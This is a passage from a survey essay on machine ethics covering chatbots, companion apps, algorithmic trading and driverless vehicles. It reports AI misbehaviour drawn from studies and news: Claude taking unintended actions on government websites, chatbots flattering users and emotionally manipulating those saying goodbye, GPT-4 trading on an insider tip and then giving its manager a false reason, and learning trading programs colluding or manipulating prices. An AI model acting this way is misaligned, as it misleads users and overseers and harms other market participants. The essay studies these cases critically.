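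Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that on 9 October, the day Anthropic published its report, Trump administration officials said they were now requiring AI companies to notify affected parties about such incidents. This should shorten the nine days between discovery and disclosure, but not the 72 days before discovery, because a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed.

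## Chatbots

A chatbot is a program that acts by producing typed or spoken language for the person it is conversing with. If developers connect the same model to tools, it becomes a software agent. The false murder tip could do harm only if somebody at the police department read it and acted on it, and a chatbot likewise affects the world only through the people who receive its words. heise online's *The GOODBOT Project*, Bendel's account of a chatbot he designed, describes the chatbot's activities as language activities, so the chatbot can show consideration for the user only through what it says. A reply can still insult someone, promise them a refund or put them off seeing a doctor.

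A chatbot is autonomous in composing replies and usually in nothing else. The user starts the exchange, picks the subject and can end it at any time, but no one approves each reply. A furniture shop that uses a chatbot to answer customers, for example, has authorised a whole class of answers in advance without knowing what they will be. The user's only protection against a bad reply is not to believe it, which may be enough for someone buying a sofa but not for a child or someone in despair.

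### Appropriateness and truth

In his ict article, Bendel singled out two moral questions about machines that use language: whether what they communicate is appropriate and whether it is true.

His student's test, which Robophilosophy's *A Look Back at GOODBOT* dates to 2012, was about the first. The student typed sentences such as "I want to kill myself" and "I want to cut myself" into various chatbots, and also told them of a wish to kill people. Most of the bots failed, as the opening section described, and Bendel thought some of the answers might have been deadly for a user in real danger. The test was a term paper, so it is weak evidence of how often such bots failed, but it did show that people can bring a chatbot problems its owner never considered. The bots were not built for counseling, but Bendel reports that young people with worries sometimes turned to them.

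His concern about truth came from his doctoral work on tutoring programs. A learner who trusts a mistaken tutor learns something false and may later act on it. But a reply can be true and still be the wrong one to give, as with the hotline number in the student's test, which may well have been genuine.

### GOODBOT and LIEBOT

Bendel had three students build GOODBOT in 2013 and 2014 to show that a chatbot could respond better. It first asked for the user's name, age, gender and place of residence, then scored what the user typed. Most inputs left the score unchanged, but emotive words that the designers had anticipated could raise it. If the total indicated a risk, the bot escalated in three steps. In the first two, it asked further questions and tried to calm or console the user. In the third, it offered to open the website of an emergency hotline, chosen by the location of the user's IP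 address. Bendel has also described this step as handing over to a human being, but in the prototype the user had to make contact.

The bot depends on its designers guessing the right words. Someone who types "I've found a new home for my dog" may be in more danger than someone who says an exam nearly killed them. Bendel acknowledged that the bot would need extensive testing before anyone used it where errors could be serious. He had also considered having such bots call the police automatically. This would reach people who can't bring themselves to phone, but it would also send officers to the homes of people who had been joking.

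GOODBOT had seven rules, and the students had to change two of them. The fourth prohibited lying, so they added an exception for cases where the truth would hurt the user, which puts appropriateness above truth. Under the sixth, the bot was "not a snitch" and didn't evaluate conversations. But a bot that evaluates nothing can't detect that its user is in danger, so the students allowed evaluation solely to improve its replies. BESTBOT, a successor, made this conflict worse because it also read users' facial expressions, which let it recognise more problems but required closer monitoring.

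For LIEBOT, Bendel reversed the fourth rule. *The Liebot Project* (Bendel, Schwegler and Richards, 2016) lists its aims as building a lying chatbot and investigating the opportunities and risks of immoral machines. Kevin Schwegler, then a student, programmed LIEBOT to turn true statements into false ones using seven strategies. In the summer of 2016, it used information from Yahoo to produce the then-false claim that Donald Trump was President of the United States.

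Lying normally requires an intention to deceive, which LIEBOT didn't have. One suggestion in robophilosophy is that it lies on behalf of its creators, who did. Language models that make things up, or "hallucinate", are different because nobody need have intended the falsehood. This difference affects who is to blame, but matters little to a user who believes the answer. In Teachtoday's interview *The moral of the machine*, Bendel said LIEBOT had shown that systematic lying by machines can damage trust as much as lying by people. The prototype is good evidence that such a machine is possible, but the claim about trust needs evidence about how people react.

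### Replies to people in danger

Language models do much better than the bots of 2012, though unevenly. In a 2025 study, Ryan McBain and colleagues put 30 questions about suicide to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, 100 times each. Thirteen clinicians had rated how risky a direct answer to each would be. None of the three models directly answered the questions in the highest risk group. In the next group down, ChatGPT answered directly 78 per cent of the time, Claude 69 per cent and Gemini 20 per cent. But Gemini also often declined to answer harmless questions about statistics.

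These were single questions, while a person in distress may talk to a chatbot for hours. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. In October it estimated that 0.15 per cent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. Even a small rate of bad replies would therefore reach many people, though the figure doesn't show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal.

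A chatbot's purpose seems to make a large difference. Also in 2025, Ryan Brewster and colleagues tested 25 chatbots by posing as teenagers in a crisis, such as suicidal thoughts or a sexual assault. General assistants responded appropriately 83 per cent of the time, and companion bots 22 per cent. Newer models may do better on all these tests.

### Flattery and persuasion

A chatbot can also do harm by flattering its users. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot. The researchers assigned people at random to a flattering or a less flattering version, so there is good evidence that the flattery caused the differences between the groups. The flattered participants were more convinced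 that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering bot more highly and were more inclined to use it again, which gives companies a reason to keep it flattering. The experiments measured intentions, so we don't know whether the participants' relationships suffered.

In another 2025 study, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with 19 language models. Additional training made the models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and instructions made them up to 27 per cent more so. The models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive tended to make those claims less accurate. Unlike LIEBOT, which Schwegler programmed to lie, these models were not instructed to do so. The researchers paid people to take part, however, and it is harder to get people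 to argue with a chatbot about politics in everyday life.

In December 2025, a coalition of attorneys general wrote to 13 companies about such risks. According to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, they wanted safety tests, clear warnings and recall procedures like those for faulty cars.

### Loneliness and dependence

The polling firm Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital ran the largest recent survey on AI companionship, questioning 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries between May and August 2026. Pplware's *Amigos reais ou virtuais* reports that in the median country, 33 per cent had used AI as a companion or friend and 68 per cent had asked it for advice about a worry or decision. About 93 per cent had a friend they mostly saw in person, so most young people with an AI companion weren't using it because they had no friends.

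Young people who used AI as a companion had about 70 per cent higher odds of reporting high loneliness than other young people, after adjustment for other factors. The increase in probability is smaller. If 25 per cent of the other young people reported high loneliness, their odds would be 1 to 3, and odds 70 per cent higher would correspond to about 36 per cent.

This is a correlation. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) quotes the researchers' warning that loneliness might lead young people to AI, that AI might affect their social lives, or that something else might explain both. The sample may also overrepresent AI users, because Gallup used non-random online samples in 14 of the countries, according to Infobae's *Un tercio de los jóvenes de 15 a 22 años usa chatbots* (2026), and people who answer online surveys may use AI more than others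 do.

Experiments can provide better evidence about cause, but the results so far are mixed. Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2025) found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person, and more than watching videos, but they followed people for a week at most. Cathy Fang and colleagues, from MIT and OpenAI, followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks in 2025. The heaviest users were lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable. The researchers assigned the kind of conversation and whether it was in text or voice, which made fairly little difference. They didn't assign the amount of use, and everyone in the study had a chatbot, so it's unclear whether heavy use made people lonely or lonely people used it heavily.

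### Shop assistant, tutor, counsellor

For a shop's chatbot, the main question is usually whether what it says is true, and the shop can correct most mistakes with money. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline refused to pay and argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and awarded him about C$650 in damages. The airline had confused the two senses of "autonomous", and the tribunal was right to treat the chatbot as part of the airline's website.

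A chatbot tutor can harm a student's learning even when its answers are correct. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school students different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Those with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48 per cent better in practice than students without one, but 17 per cent worse in a later exam taken without chatbots. A version that gave hints prepared with teachers largely avoided the lower exam results. Giving the answer straight away may defeat the purpose of tutoring, although it is good service when a customer asks the price of a sofa.

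The user of a counselling chatbot is vulnerable from the start and may need to hear something unwelcome. Therabot, a therapy chatbot developed by researchers at Dartmouth College, was tested in a 2025 trial of 210 adults with mental health problems. Symptoms of depression fell by 51 per cent on average in the Therabot group, considerably more than among people on a waiting list. Staff monitored the messages and could step in. The comparison with a waiting list doesn't show that Therabot is as good as a human therapist, and the result can't be applied to chatbots that are merely presented as therapists. Engadget's *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand* reports that Pennsylvania has sued the companion service Character.AI over bots that posed as doctors.

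Users also move from one task to another without noticing. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* describes a survey of American adults who use AI companions, including those who use them only for amusement. Of these users, 67 per cent had used their companion for advice on health or lifestyle and 41 per cent for advice on money. A bot that is agreeable company may still give bad advice on these subjects.

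### Character.AI as a companion

Character.AI opened to the public in 2022. Its users invent characters, give them a personality and a greeting, and can publish them for others to talk to. It has about 12 million monthly users, who spend an average of two hours a day on it, according to Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026). Unlike a shop assistant, a companion chatbot has no task whose completion would end the conversation.

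Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida who had become attached to one of Character.AI's characters, killed himself in 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October, accusing the service of causing his death by abusing him sexually and emotionally. Other families sued too. In 2025 Character.AI barred under-18s from chatting with its characters. Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that Character.AI, its founders and Google, which had close ties to the company, settled Garcia's case and four others in January 2026. Because her case was settled, no trial tested whether the chatbot caused Setzer's death.

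Character.ai filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for the platform, with an offer of over $32 million. Forty-two attorneys general had objected to the sale. IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm* reports that the sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The accounts included conversations about self-harm with "therapist" characters, and risk scores the company had given to users it flagged.

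Character.AI replies that the chats are moving with the platform so that users can keep their characters, and that this is not a sale to a data buyer. It also says it won't transfer any under-18 accounts, but a 14-year-old who registered as 19 would presumably count as an adult. The attorneys general also complained that the purchase contract didn't oblige the buyer to honour the existing privacy policy or deletion requests. A Delaware court has scheduled hearings on the sale for 7 and 8 December.

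A companion chatbot needs to notice when a user is in danger, but a company that goes bankrupt can sell its records of who was in danger and when. The students who limited GOODBOT's evaluation of its users had foreseen part of this problem.

### Disclosure and companion laws

GOODBOT's first rule was to make clear that it was a machine. The EU's AI Act has required something similar since 2 August 2026. If a system interacts directly with people, its provider must design it so that they learn they are dealing with AI by the time the interaction begins, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The duty applies to both shop-assistant and companion chatbots.

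Disclosure helps most when people would otherwise be mistaken about what they are talking to. It helps less with companion chatbots, whose users mostly know they are talking to a machine and become attached anyway. A notice at the start may also be less effective if the character later contradicts it. Kentucky's lawsuit against Character.AI alleges that the company failed to disclose that its bots could assure children they were real, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*.

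California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, singles out companions. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that

- has a natural language interface and gives adaptive, human-like responses
- is capable of meeting a user's social needs, including by showing human-like features
- can sustain a relationship across multiple interactions.

Operators must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including a referral to a crisis service. They must disclose that the bot is artificial if a reasonable person could be misled. If they know a user is a minor, they must also, by default, remind the user every three hours that they should take a break and that the bot isn't human. This reminder resembles GOODBOT's seventh rule, that the bot should bring users back to reality after some time.

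The definition depends on what a system can do, so a company can't avoid it by calling its companion an "assistant". But the law exempts bots used only for customer service, including the kind the student tested in 2012. It exempts video game characters only if they can't discuss mental health or self-harm. The same condition should arguably apply to customer service bots, since a person in despair might type the same sentence to one of them as to a game character.

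### Do users choose freely?

Character.AI's founders thought users should decide what the service was for, according to *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). The argument for this view is that adults know they are talking to a machine, value the companionship and bear most of the risk themselves, so nobody else should decide for them. This resembles Bendel's view that owners may choose whether their vacuum cleaner spares ladybirds. Newsday reports that some users said in a survey that AI gives them companionship they couldn't get from another person, so taking it away could leave them without any.

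Dependence alone doesn't refute this argument, because people depend on their friends too. The argument is weaker when a company designs its product to make leaving difficult. Julian De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 farewells on popular companion apps in 2025 and found that the bot replied to about two in five with a manipulative message, such as one that made the user feel guilty for leaving. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such messages increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger more than enjoyment. The messages are meant to reverse a choice the user has already made. A regulator could ban them without taking a companion away from any adult who wants one.

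The argument was never strong for minors, whose choices the law restricts in many other areas because they are worse at judging long-term risks. Harrison Dupré also points to an earlier investigation which found Character.AI emailing under-age users to recommend conversations with AI versions of school shooters, so users didn't always start the exchange. Excluding minors may leave some of them with nobody to talk to, and it works only if the company knows which users are minors. Reliable age checks may require identity documents or face scans, which the company would then hold along with the chats.

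## Algorithmic trading systems

Bendel lists these machines as computers for automated trading, and few others on the list act so much faster than people can follow. An order on a stock exchange takes effect as soon as the exchange's computer matches it, whereas people can decide not to believe a chatbot. The other party is usually a stranger who doesn't know whether a person or a program placed the order.

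### The legal definition

MiFID II, the EU's main directive on financial markets, defines algorithmic trading in Article 4(1)(39) as trading in financial instruments where a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of orders, with limited or no human intervention. The FCA's *algorithmic trading*, a glossary entry in the British regulator's handbook, gives the same examples of parameters as the directive: whether to place the order, its timing, price and quantity, and how to manage it afterwards. The definition excludes systems that only route orders to exchanges, process orders without determining any parameter, confirm orders, or handle trades after execution.

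Human intervention in trading can be substantial and still count as "limited". CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* explains guidance that ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, issued in February 2026. Under this guidance, trading can count as algorithmic even if a person intervenes before the order goes out, because the algorithm may already have determined the price or quantity. The definition would therefore cover both the program described earlier that waits for a trader's approval and one that places orders without human input.

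High-frequency trading is a narrower category than algorithmic trading. According to RegTech Intelligence, it requires equipment that minimises delays, large numbers of messages, and a system that initiates, generates, routes or executes orders without human intervention in each order.

### One order, step by step

Suppose a program trades shares in a fund that tracks a stock index. Futures on the same index, which are contracts to buy or sell it later at a fixed price, trade on another exchange.

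1. Market data: the program receives prices from both exchanges. The future has just jumped.
2. Signal: the program calculates that a share in the fund is now worth £50.04. Someone's earlier offer to sell 1,000 shares at £50.00 is still open.
3. Order: trading costs 1p a share, so the program expects a profit of 3p. It creates an order to buy 1,000 shares at no more than £50.00.
4. Risk check: separate software compares the order with the firm's limits on price, order size and total holdings, and lets it through.
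5. Execution: the exchange's computer matches the order with the offer. A faster buyer has already taken 400 shares, so the program gets 600 and cancels the rest of its order.
6. Second risk check: the program records its new holding and tries to sell it at £50.04. If the day's losses pass a set amount, it stops trading.

The first five steps might take less than a thousandth of a second, and the expected profit is £18. Nobody sees this order before it goes out. People authorise a class of orders in advance by choosing and testing the strategy and setting the limits. They also supervise the result, since they can watch the totals during the day and shut the program down.

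### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it made an error that cost it more than $460 million. The US markets regulator, the SEC, describes the error in its settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight's order router split customers' "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent those to the exchanges. It still contained an old function, Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when the parent order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere and didn't retest the function. In July 2012 a technician installing new software missed one of the router's eight servers. The new software reused the setting that had switched Power Peg on. When the market opened, the missed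 server ran Power Peg without its counter and kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete.

In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into some four million trades, or about 1,480 a second. At two seconds per trade, one person would have needed more than a year of full-time work to approve them all. Approving the 212 customer orders would have been easy, but it would not have caught the problem because the orders themselves were fine.

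Supervision also failed. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but these weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. The main monitoring tool gave no automatic warnings and didn't display the limits, so the person watching had to remember them. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers then started running Power Peg too.

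The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, but exceeding that limit did not stop the router. Knight's positions grew by nearly $2.5 million a second on average, to about $6.65 billion. A limit that automatically stopped trading might have ended the episode almost immediately. People control a machine this fast mainly by setting limits that another machine enforces.

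Such limits work only if people can't dismiss them. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares mistakenly created an order for $444 billion. Some of the bank's controls blocked part of the order, but others only produced warnings, and the trader could dismiss all 711 without reading most of them. An algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares by the time the trader cancelled the order, and Nordic share prices fell sharply. The law firm Linklaters reports that ESMA's guidance draws on that crash and covers both "hard" blocks and "soft" ones, which a person can override.

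Knight's router also shows a difficulty with the legal definition in MiFID II, which exempts systems that only route orders. The router probably wouldn't have been exempt, since it determined how to divide each order, but it was close to the exemption and did more damage than most trading strategies could.

### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and then mostly recovered, all within about half an hour. US regulators traced the start of the plunge to an investment company that wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The company had set its program to sell at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

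High-frequency firms bought some of the contracts and began trading them back and forth among themselves. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster, although few buyers wanted to keep the contracts. Other firms' programs withdrew because prices were moving too quickly, which left even fewer buyers. A five-second pause in futures trading helped stop the fall. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, cites research finding that high-frequency traders amplified the crash but didn't trigger it.

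Knight's loss came from one faulty system at one firm, whereas the harm in the flash crash came from the way trading programs interacted. Most of those programs did what their owners had designed them to do, and testing each one alone would probably have revealed nothing alarming. Withdrawing from a falling market was prudent for each firm. It is therefore much harder to say who should have acted differently.

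### Fast and slow traders

In the worked example, the trader who offered shares at £50.00 lost 4p on each one because they couldn't withdraw the offer in time. Eric Budish and colleagues, whose work Aldridge summarises, call this "sniping" and compare the resulting race for speed to a prisoner's dilemma. A firm that buys faster equipment can snipe its rivals' offers, but if every firm buys it, they have all spent the money and none is ahead. Investors pay for this through a wider gap between the prices at which they can buy and sell.

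In a 2022 paper, Matteo Aquilina and colleagues measured these races using 2015 message data from the London Stock Exchange. They estimated that the races cost traders about 0.5 basis points, or 50p on a £10,000 trade, and around $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. Hardly anyone would notice 50p, and a saver whose pension fund paid it may not know that the fund traded that day. No individual has much reason to complain, so regulators have to look for the harm themselves.

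Automated trading has also helped small investors. Aldridge notes that it narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices, which means many people may pay less than they did when human dealers set the prices. The complaint about fairness is therefore stronger against the race for speed than against automation itself.

One remedy is the batch auction, in which the exchange collects orders for a short interval and executes them together at a single price. Arriving a microsecond earlier then gives no advantage. Taiwan's switch from batch auctions to continuous trading in 2020 shows that a change can improve a market as a whole and still be unfair to its slowest members. Smaller companies' shares became easier to trade and their prices reflected information better, but faster traders took more of the gains and individual investors in those companies lost more.

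### Programs that learn to collude

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) studied whether learning programs would compete with each other or jointly restrain their trading. Their simulated market had two informed traders, who knew an asset's true value in each period before placing orders, and a noise trader, who bought or sold at random. A market maker set the price from the total orders, and a group of slower investors responded only to the price.

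Traders can earn more by trading less, because their orders move the price. Suppose, in a simpler market, that a share is worth £12 more than its current price, each share that two traders buy raises the price by 1p, and both pay the final price. If they compete, each buys 400 shares, the price rises by £8, and each earns £4 × 400 = £1,600. If they act as a cartel, each buys only 300, the price rises by £6, and each earns £1,800. But a trader who cheats by buying 450 while the other buys 300 earns £2,025, so cartels usually need some way to punish cheating.

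The programs used Q-learning, a method of trial and error. Each program kept a table with an estimated value, Q, for every possible order in every situation. After each trade it updated one entry:

new Q(s, x) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, x) + α × [profit + ρ × best Q(s′)]

Here s is the situation, x is the order, and best Q(s′) is the highest value in the table for the next situation. The weight on new experience, α, was 0.01, and the weight on future profits, ρ, was 0.95. The programs usually chose the order with the highest value but sometimes tried a random one, less often over time. They couldn't communicate, and they remembered only the last period's price and value.

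Dou and colleagues measured collusion by comparing the average profit π with the profits under competition (πN) and under a perfect cartel (πM):

Δ = (π − πN) / (πM − πN)

A Δ of 0 means full competition and 1 means a perfect cartel. In the example above, a profit of £1,700 would give a Δ of 0.5. Over 1,000 simulations for each setting, the average Δ was above 0 at every level of noise, and highest when noise was very low or very high.

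With little noise, an unusual price was good evidence that somebody had cheated, and the programs learned to respond by trading aggressively, which reduced everyone's profits. With a lot of noise, bold orders sometimes lost money by chance. Both programs then stopped placing them, so they couldn't learn that the losses were due to chance, and they became too cautious. The researchers call the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". Both mechanisms made prices less informative and raised the programs' profits at the expense of others in the market.

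### Is it really collusion?

Brown (2025) objects in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* that collusion means a secret agreement, and that the programs had neither an agreement nor any intent. He is right about the ordinary meaning of the word. Other investors lose money whether or not the behavior is called collusion, but the word matters for blame, because two programs that have become too cautious haven't conspired against anyone.

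In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) devised a test that separates these cases. They copied a running market, forced one program to cheat in the copy, and checked whether its rival retaliated. In their main trading market, Q-learning programs held back almost as much as a cartel would, but the rival didn't react to cheating, and cheating was profitable. With very little noise, the rival did respond, but too weakly to make cheating unprofitable. This market had no slower investors. Dou and colleagues also expect excessive caution in such markets, so the test supports that part of their account. It doesn't settle whether the programs punish cheating when slower investors are present.

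Yang (2025), discussing the paper at a workshop, questioned whether anyone would train a trading program for so long, or have enough data to do it, when market conditions keep changing. The simulations took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle, which at 1,000 periods a second is between six hours and more than eight years of trading. The shorter runs seem feasible for a high-frequency firm, but the market would have to stay much the same throughout. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) addresses a similar problem in shop prices by using newer learning methods, so slow learning may not be a lasting protection against collusion.

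Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, argues that the results should carry over well to real markets because the programs don't distinguish a laboratory from a real market. This removes one difficulty of experiments on people, but it doesn't answer Yang, since a real market can differ from a simulated one whether or not the program detects the difference.

### Manipulation without intent

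Spoofing means placing orders with the intent to cancel them, so that other traders misjudge supply and demand. Someone who wants to buy cheaply might post large sell orders, wait for the price to fall, buy, and then cancel the sell orders. Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, pleaded guilty to spoofing in 2016. American prosecutors had said that his trading contributed to the flash crash.

In *Autonomous Agents in Financial Markets* (2016), the computer scientist Michael Wellman ranked trading programs by how much initiative they take. The simplest look for existing price gaps, while those that take the most initiative move prices themselves, for instance by spoofing. Sarao planned his spoofing, but according to an article from the Future of Life Institute, Wellman thinks a program could learn to spoof by itself. A program whose only goal is profit may discover, without any concept of deception,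 that posting and cancelling certain orders tends to be followed by good trades.

Goldstein describes a follow-up simulation study in which he, Dou and Ji gave learning programs some ability to plan ahead. The programs pushed a price above the asset's true value and sold to trend-following investors. Nobody had programmed this strategy, and the programs hadn't communicated with one another.

Laws that depend on intent are hard to apply to such cases. In American law, spoofing requires an intent to cancel the order before execution. Under the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, an order can count as manipulation if it is likely to give a misleading signal, regardless of intent. This test suits machines better, but regulators must recognise manipulation from its pattern, and legitimate programs also routinely cancel orders, as the one in the worked example did. Goldstein wants regulators to rely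 less on intent for algorithmic trading. That seems right for deciding when to stop a program, though intent should still matter when deciding whether to imprison someone.

### Language models that trade

Language models can write down their reasons, which may help with the problem of intent, but the reasons they report can be false. In 2023 Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research had GPT-4 manage a simulated share portfolio and gave it an insider tip. It often traded on the tip, although its manager had said that insider trading was unacceptable, and then gave the manager a different reason from the real one in its private notes.

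But notes aren't always a good guide to behaviour. Tran and Yu found that most of the models that wrote about starting price wars never started one. They also tested language models in their trading market, where GPT-5.5 traded at about the competitive level whether orders moved the price a lot or a little. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, followed much the same rule in both markets, so it looked like a cartel member in one and a reckless competitor in the other.

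Language models may be more likely to collude when they can talk to each other. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) tested them as sellers and found that they colluded more when they could exchange messages. Such messages at least leave a record that regulators could read.

Professional traders interviewed in St. Clair's *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (2026) think AI agents won't replace them for some time, partly because an agent might go rogue. Some amateurs are less cautious. In CNA's *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That's terrifying*, a hydrologist who had never traded before describes a platform that runs unsupervised day and night on prediction markets, where people bet on future events. The hydrologist worries that thousands of similar systems depend on the same few language models. If one of these models misreads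 a news report, many accounts could sell at the same moment without any coordination between their owners.

### Is it enough that the firm answers?

Someone could accept all this and still think that existing market rules are sufficient and that trading programs need no special ethics. An exchange knows which firm is behind each order, and the firm has to answer for it whether a person or a program chose the price.

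Knight's case supports this view, because Knight broke a rule requiring brokers to have controls against erroneous orders, and the SEC didn't need to show that anyone had intended the trades. Under ESMA's guidance, firms remain fully responsible even for algorithms they have outsourced, according to RegAlert's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). Jonathan Hall, of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned in 2024 that heads of trading would be responsible for their AI agents, as Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* reports. Firms therefore have a strong reason to test their programs, and the responsibility gap is narrower for trading systems than for many other machines.

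CMS finds it unclear how responsibility would work in practice when one company's algorithm generates an order and another company executes it. Rules that require intent also pose a difficulty. The lawyer Joseph Hall (2026), in *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, points out that securities laws are often written on the assumption that an identifiable person made a decision, formed an intent and stayed in control.

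The most serious problem for the view is harm that arises from the way trading programs interact. In the flash crash, every firm could have answered for its own orders and shown that they were reasonable. Two firms whose programs had separately learned to be too cautious could do the same.

Regulators have begun to consider market-wide rules. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June 2026 that keeping a human in the loop for everything agents do was unlikely to be realistic, according to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*. The Bank and other institutions are studying whether agents might behave like a herd. The Business Times' *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns* reports that they are also considering switches that would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models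 caused a crash. The five-second pause in 2010 is encouraging evidence for this approach, although a longer stop would also block people who urgently needed to sell.

Even good market rules leave open some decisions about how a trading program should behave. MiFID II requires firms whose algorithms act as market makers to keep offering prices for a set part of the trading day, except in exceptional circumstances. A crash may well be exceptional, and it is also when other traders most need someone to trade with. Withdrawing the program at once protects the firm but may deepen the crash, while continuing to trade helps others but might lose the firm a great deal of money. The firm is responsible either way, but someone still has to decide how long the program should keep offering prices.

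## Unmanned ground vehicles

Unmanned ground vehicles (UGVs) can have opposite purposes. They include driverless taxis meant to deliver passengers unharmed and armed robots on tracks built to shoot people, as well as pavement robots that deliver groceries, driverless tractors that plough fields and small military vehicles that carry ammunition.

One machine can also do different tasks. On 25 April 2026, a Ukrainian unit sent a ground robot to rescue a 77-year-old woman near the front line. Defense News' *Ukraine ramps up ground robot production to spare soldiers, haul ammo* (2026) reports that the same class of robot hauls ammunition and evacuates wounded soldiers, and that one vehicle sometimes does both in the same week.

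### What ground vehicles have in common

Any of these machines can hit someone, and the damage depends largely on kinetic energy, ½mv². A 35-kilogram delivery robot at 6 km/h has about 50 joules. A two-tonne car at 50 km/h has about 4,000 times as much, and a 36-tonne lorry at 100 km/h has about 70 times as much as the car. Lorries therefore need stricter tests than pavement robots. California began allowing driverless vehicles of more than 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) in April 2026, according to a hearing paper from the California State Assembly (2026).

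A ground vehicle can also endanger bystanders without touching them. In 2019 Emily Ackerman, a wheelchair user in Pittsburgh, reported that a delivery robot had stopped on the kerb ramp she needed to get off the road. Stopping is usually the safe choice for a small robot, but it left her in the path of traffic.

Most of these machines put animals at risk. Bendel's decision tree for braking covers animals ahead of the car, but in October 2025 a Waymo taxi in San Francisco killed KitKat, a popular shop cat that, according to the company, had gone under the car as it pulled away. Fawns lie still in long grass when a mower approaches, so a driverless mower needs something like a thermal camera to find them. Like a robot vacuum cleaner, it can stop for every doubtful shape without causing much harm.

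The debate about crash dilemmas is mostly about cars because they carry passengers. A driverless taxi that drives into a wall to avoid a child might kill its passenger, whereas a delivery robot has nobody aboard and would damage only property.

### The trolley problem on the road

The British philosopher Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem in 1967. The driver of a runaway tram can leave it on a track where it will kill five workers or steer it onto another where it will kill one. In the version for driverless cars, a car can't stop in time and must either hit a group of pedestrians or swerve into a barrier and kill its passenger.

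Such cases are probably very rare. The argument for taking them seriously is that the car's software will determine what the car does if one occurs. If developers refuse to choose, the car will still do something, perhaps something bad.

Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids pointed out in 2016 that the analogy is weak in several ways. The tram driver decides alone and in an instant, while many people can discuss a car's software for years. The tram driver also knows exactly who will die, whereas a car might calculate a 70 per cent chance that the shape ahead is a person and a 20 per cent chance that swerving would injure its passenger. Developers do have to choose in advance, but between risks rather than certain deaths.

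### The Moral Machine survey

Edmond Awad and colleagues built an online game, the Moral Machine, to learn what the public expected of self-driving cars in unavoidable crashes. Players saw two possible outcomes of a crash and chose the one they preferred. The results, published in *Nature* in 2018, covered almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

The scenarios varied nine features, including the number, age, sex and social status of the people and whether they were crossing legally. The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. People spared young characters 49 percentage points more often than old ones. The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries that included Japan and Taiwan. The preference for humans over pets was weaker in a group that included much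 of Latin America.

The players chose to take part, and many were university-educated young men, so the sample doesn't represent the world's population. The game also gave players information that a car's sensors could hardly detect, such as whether a pedestrian was a doctor.

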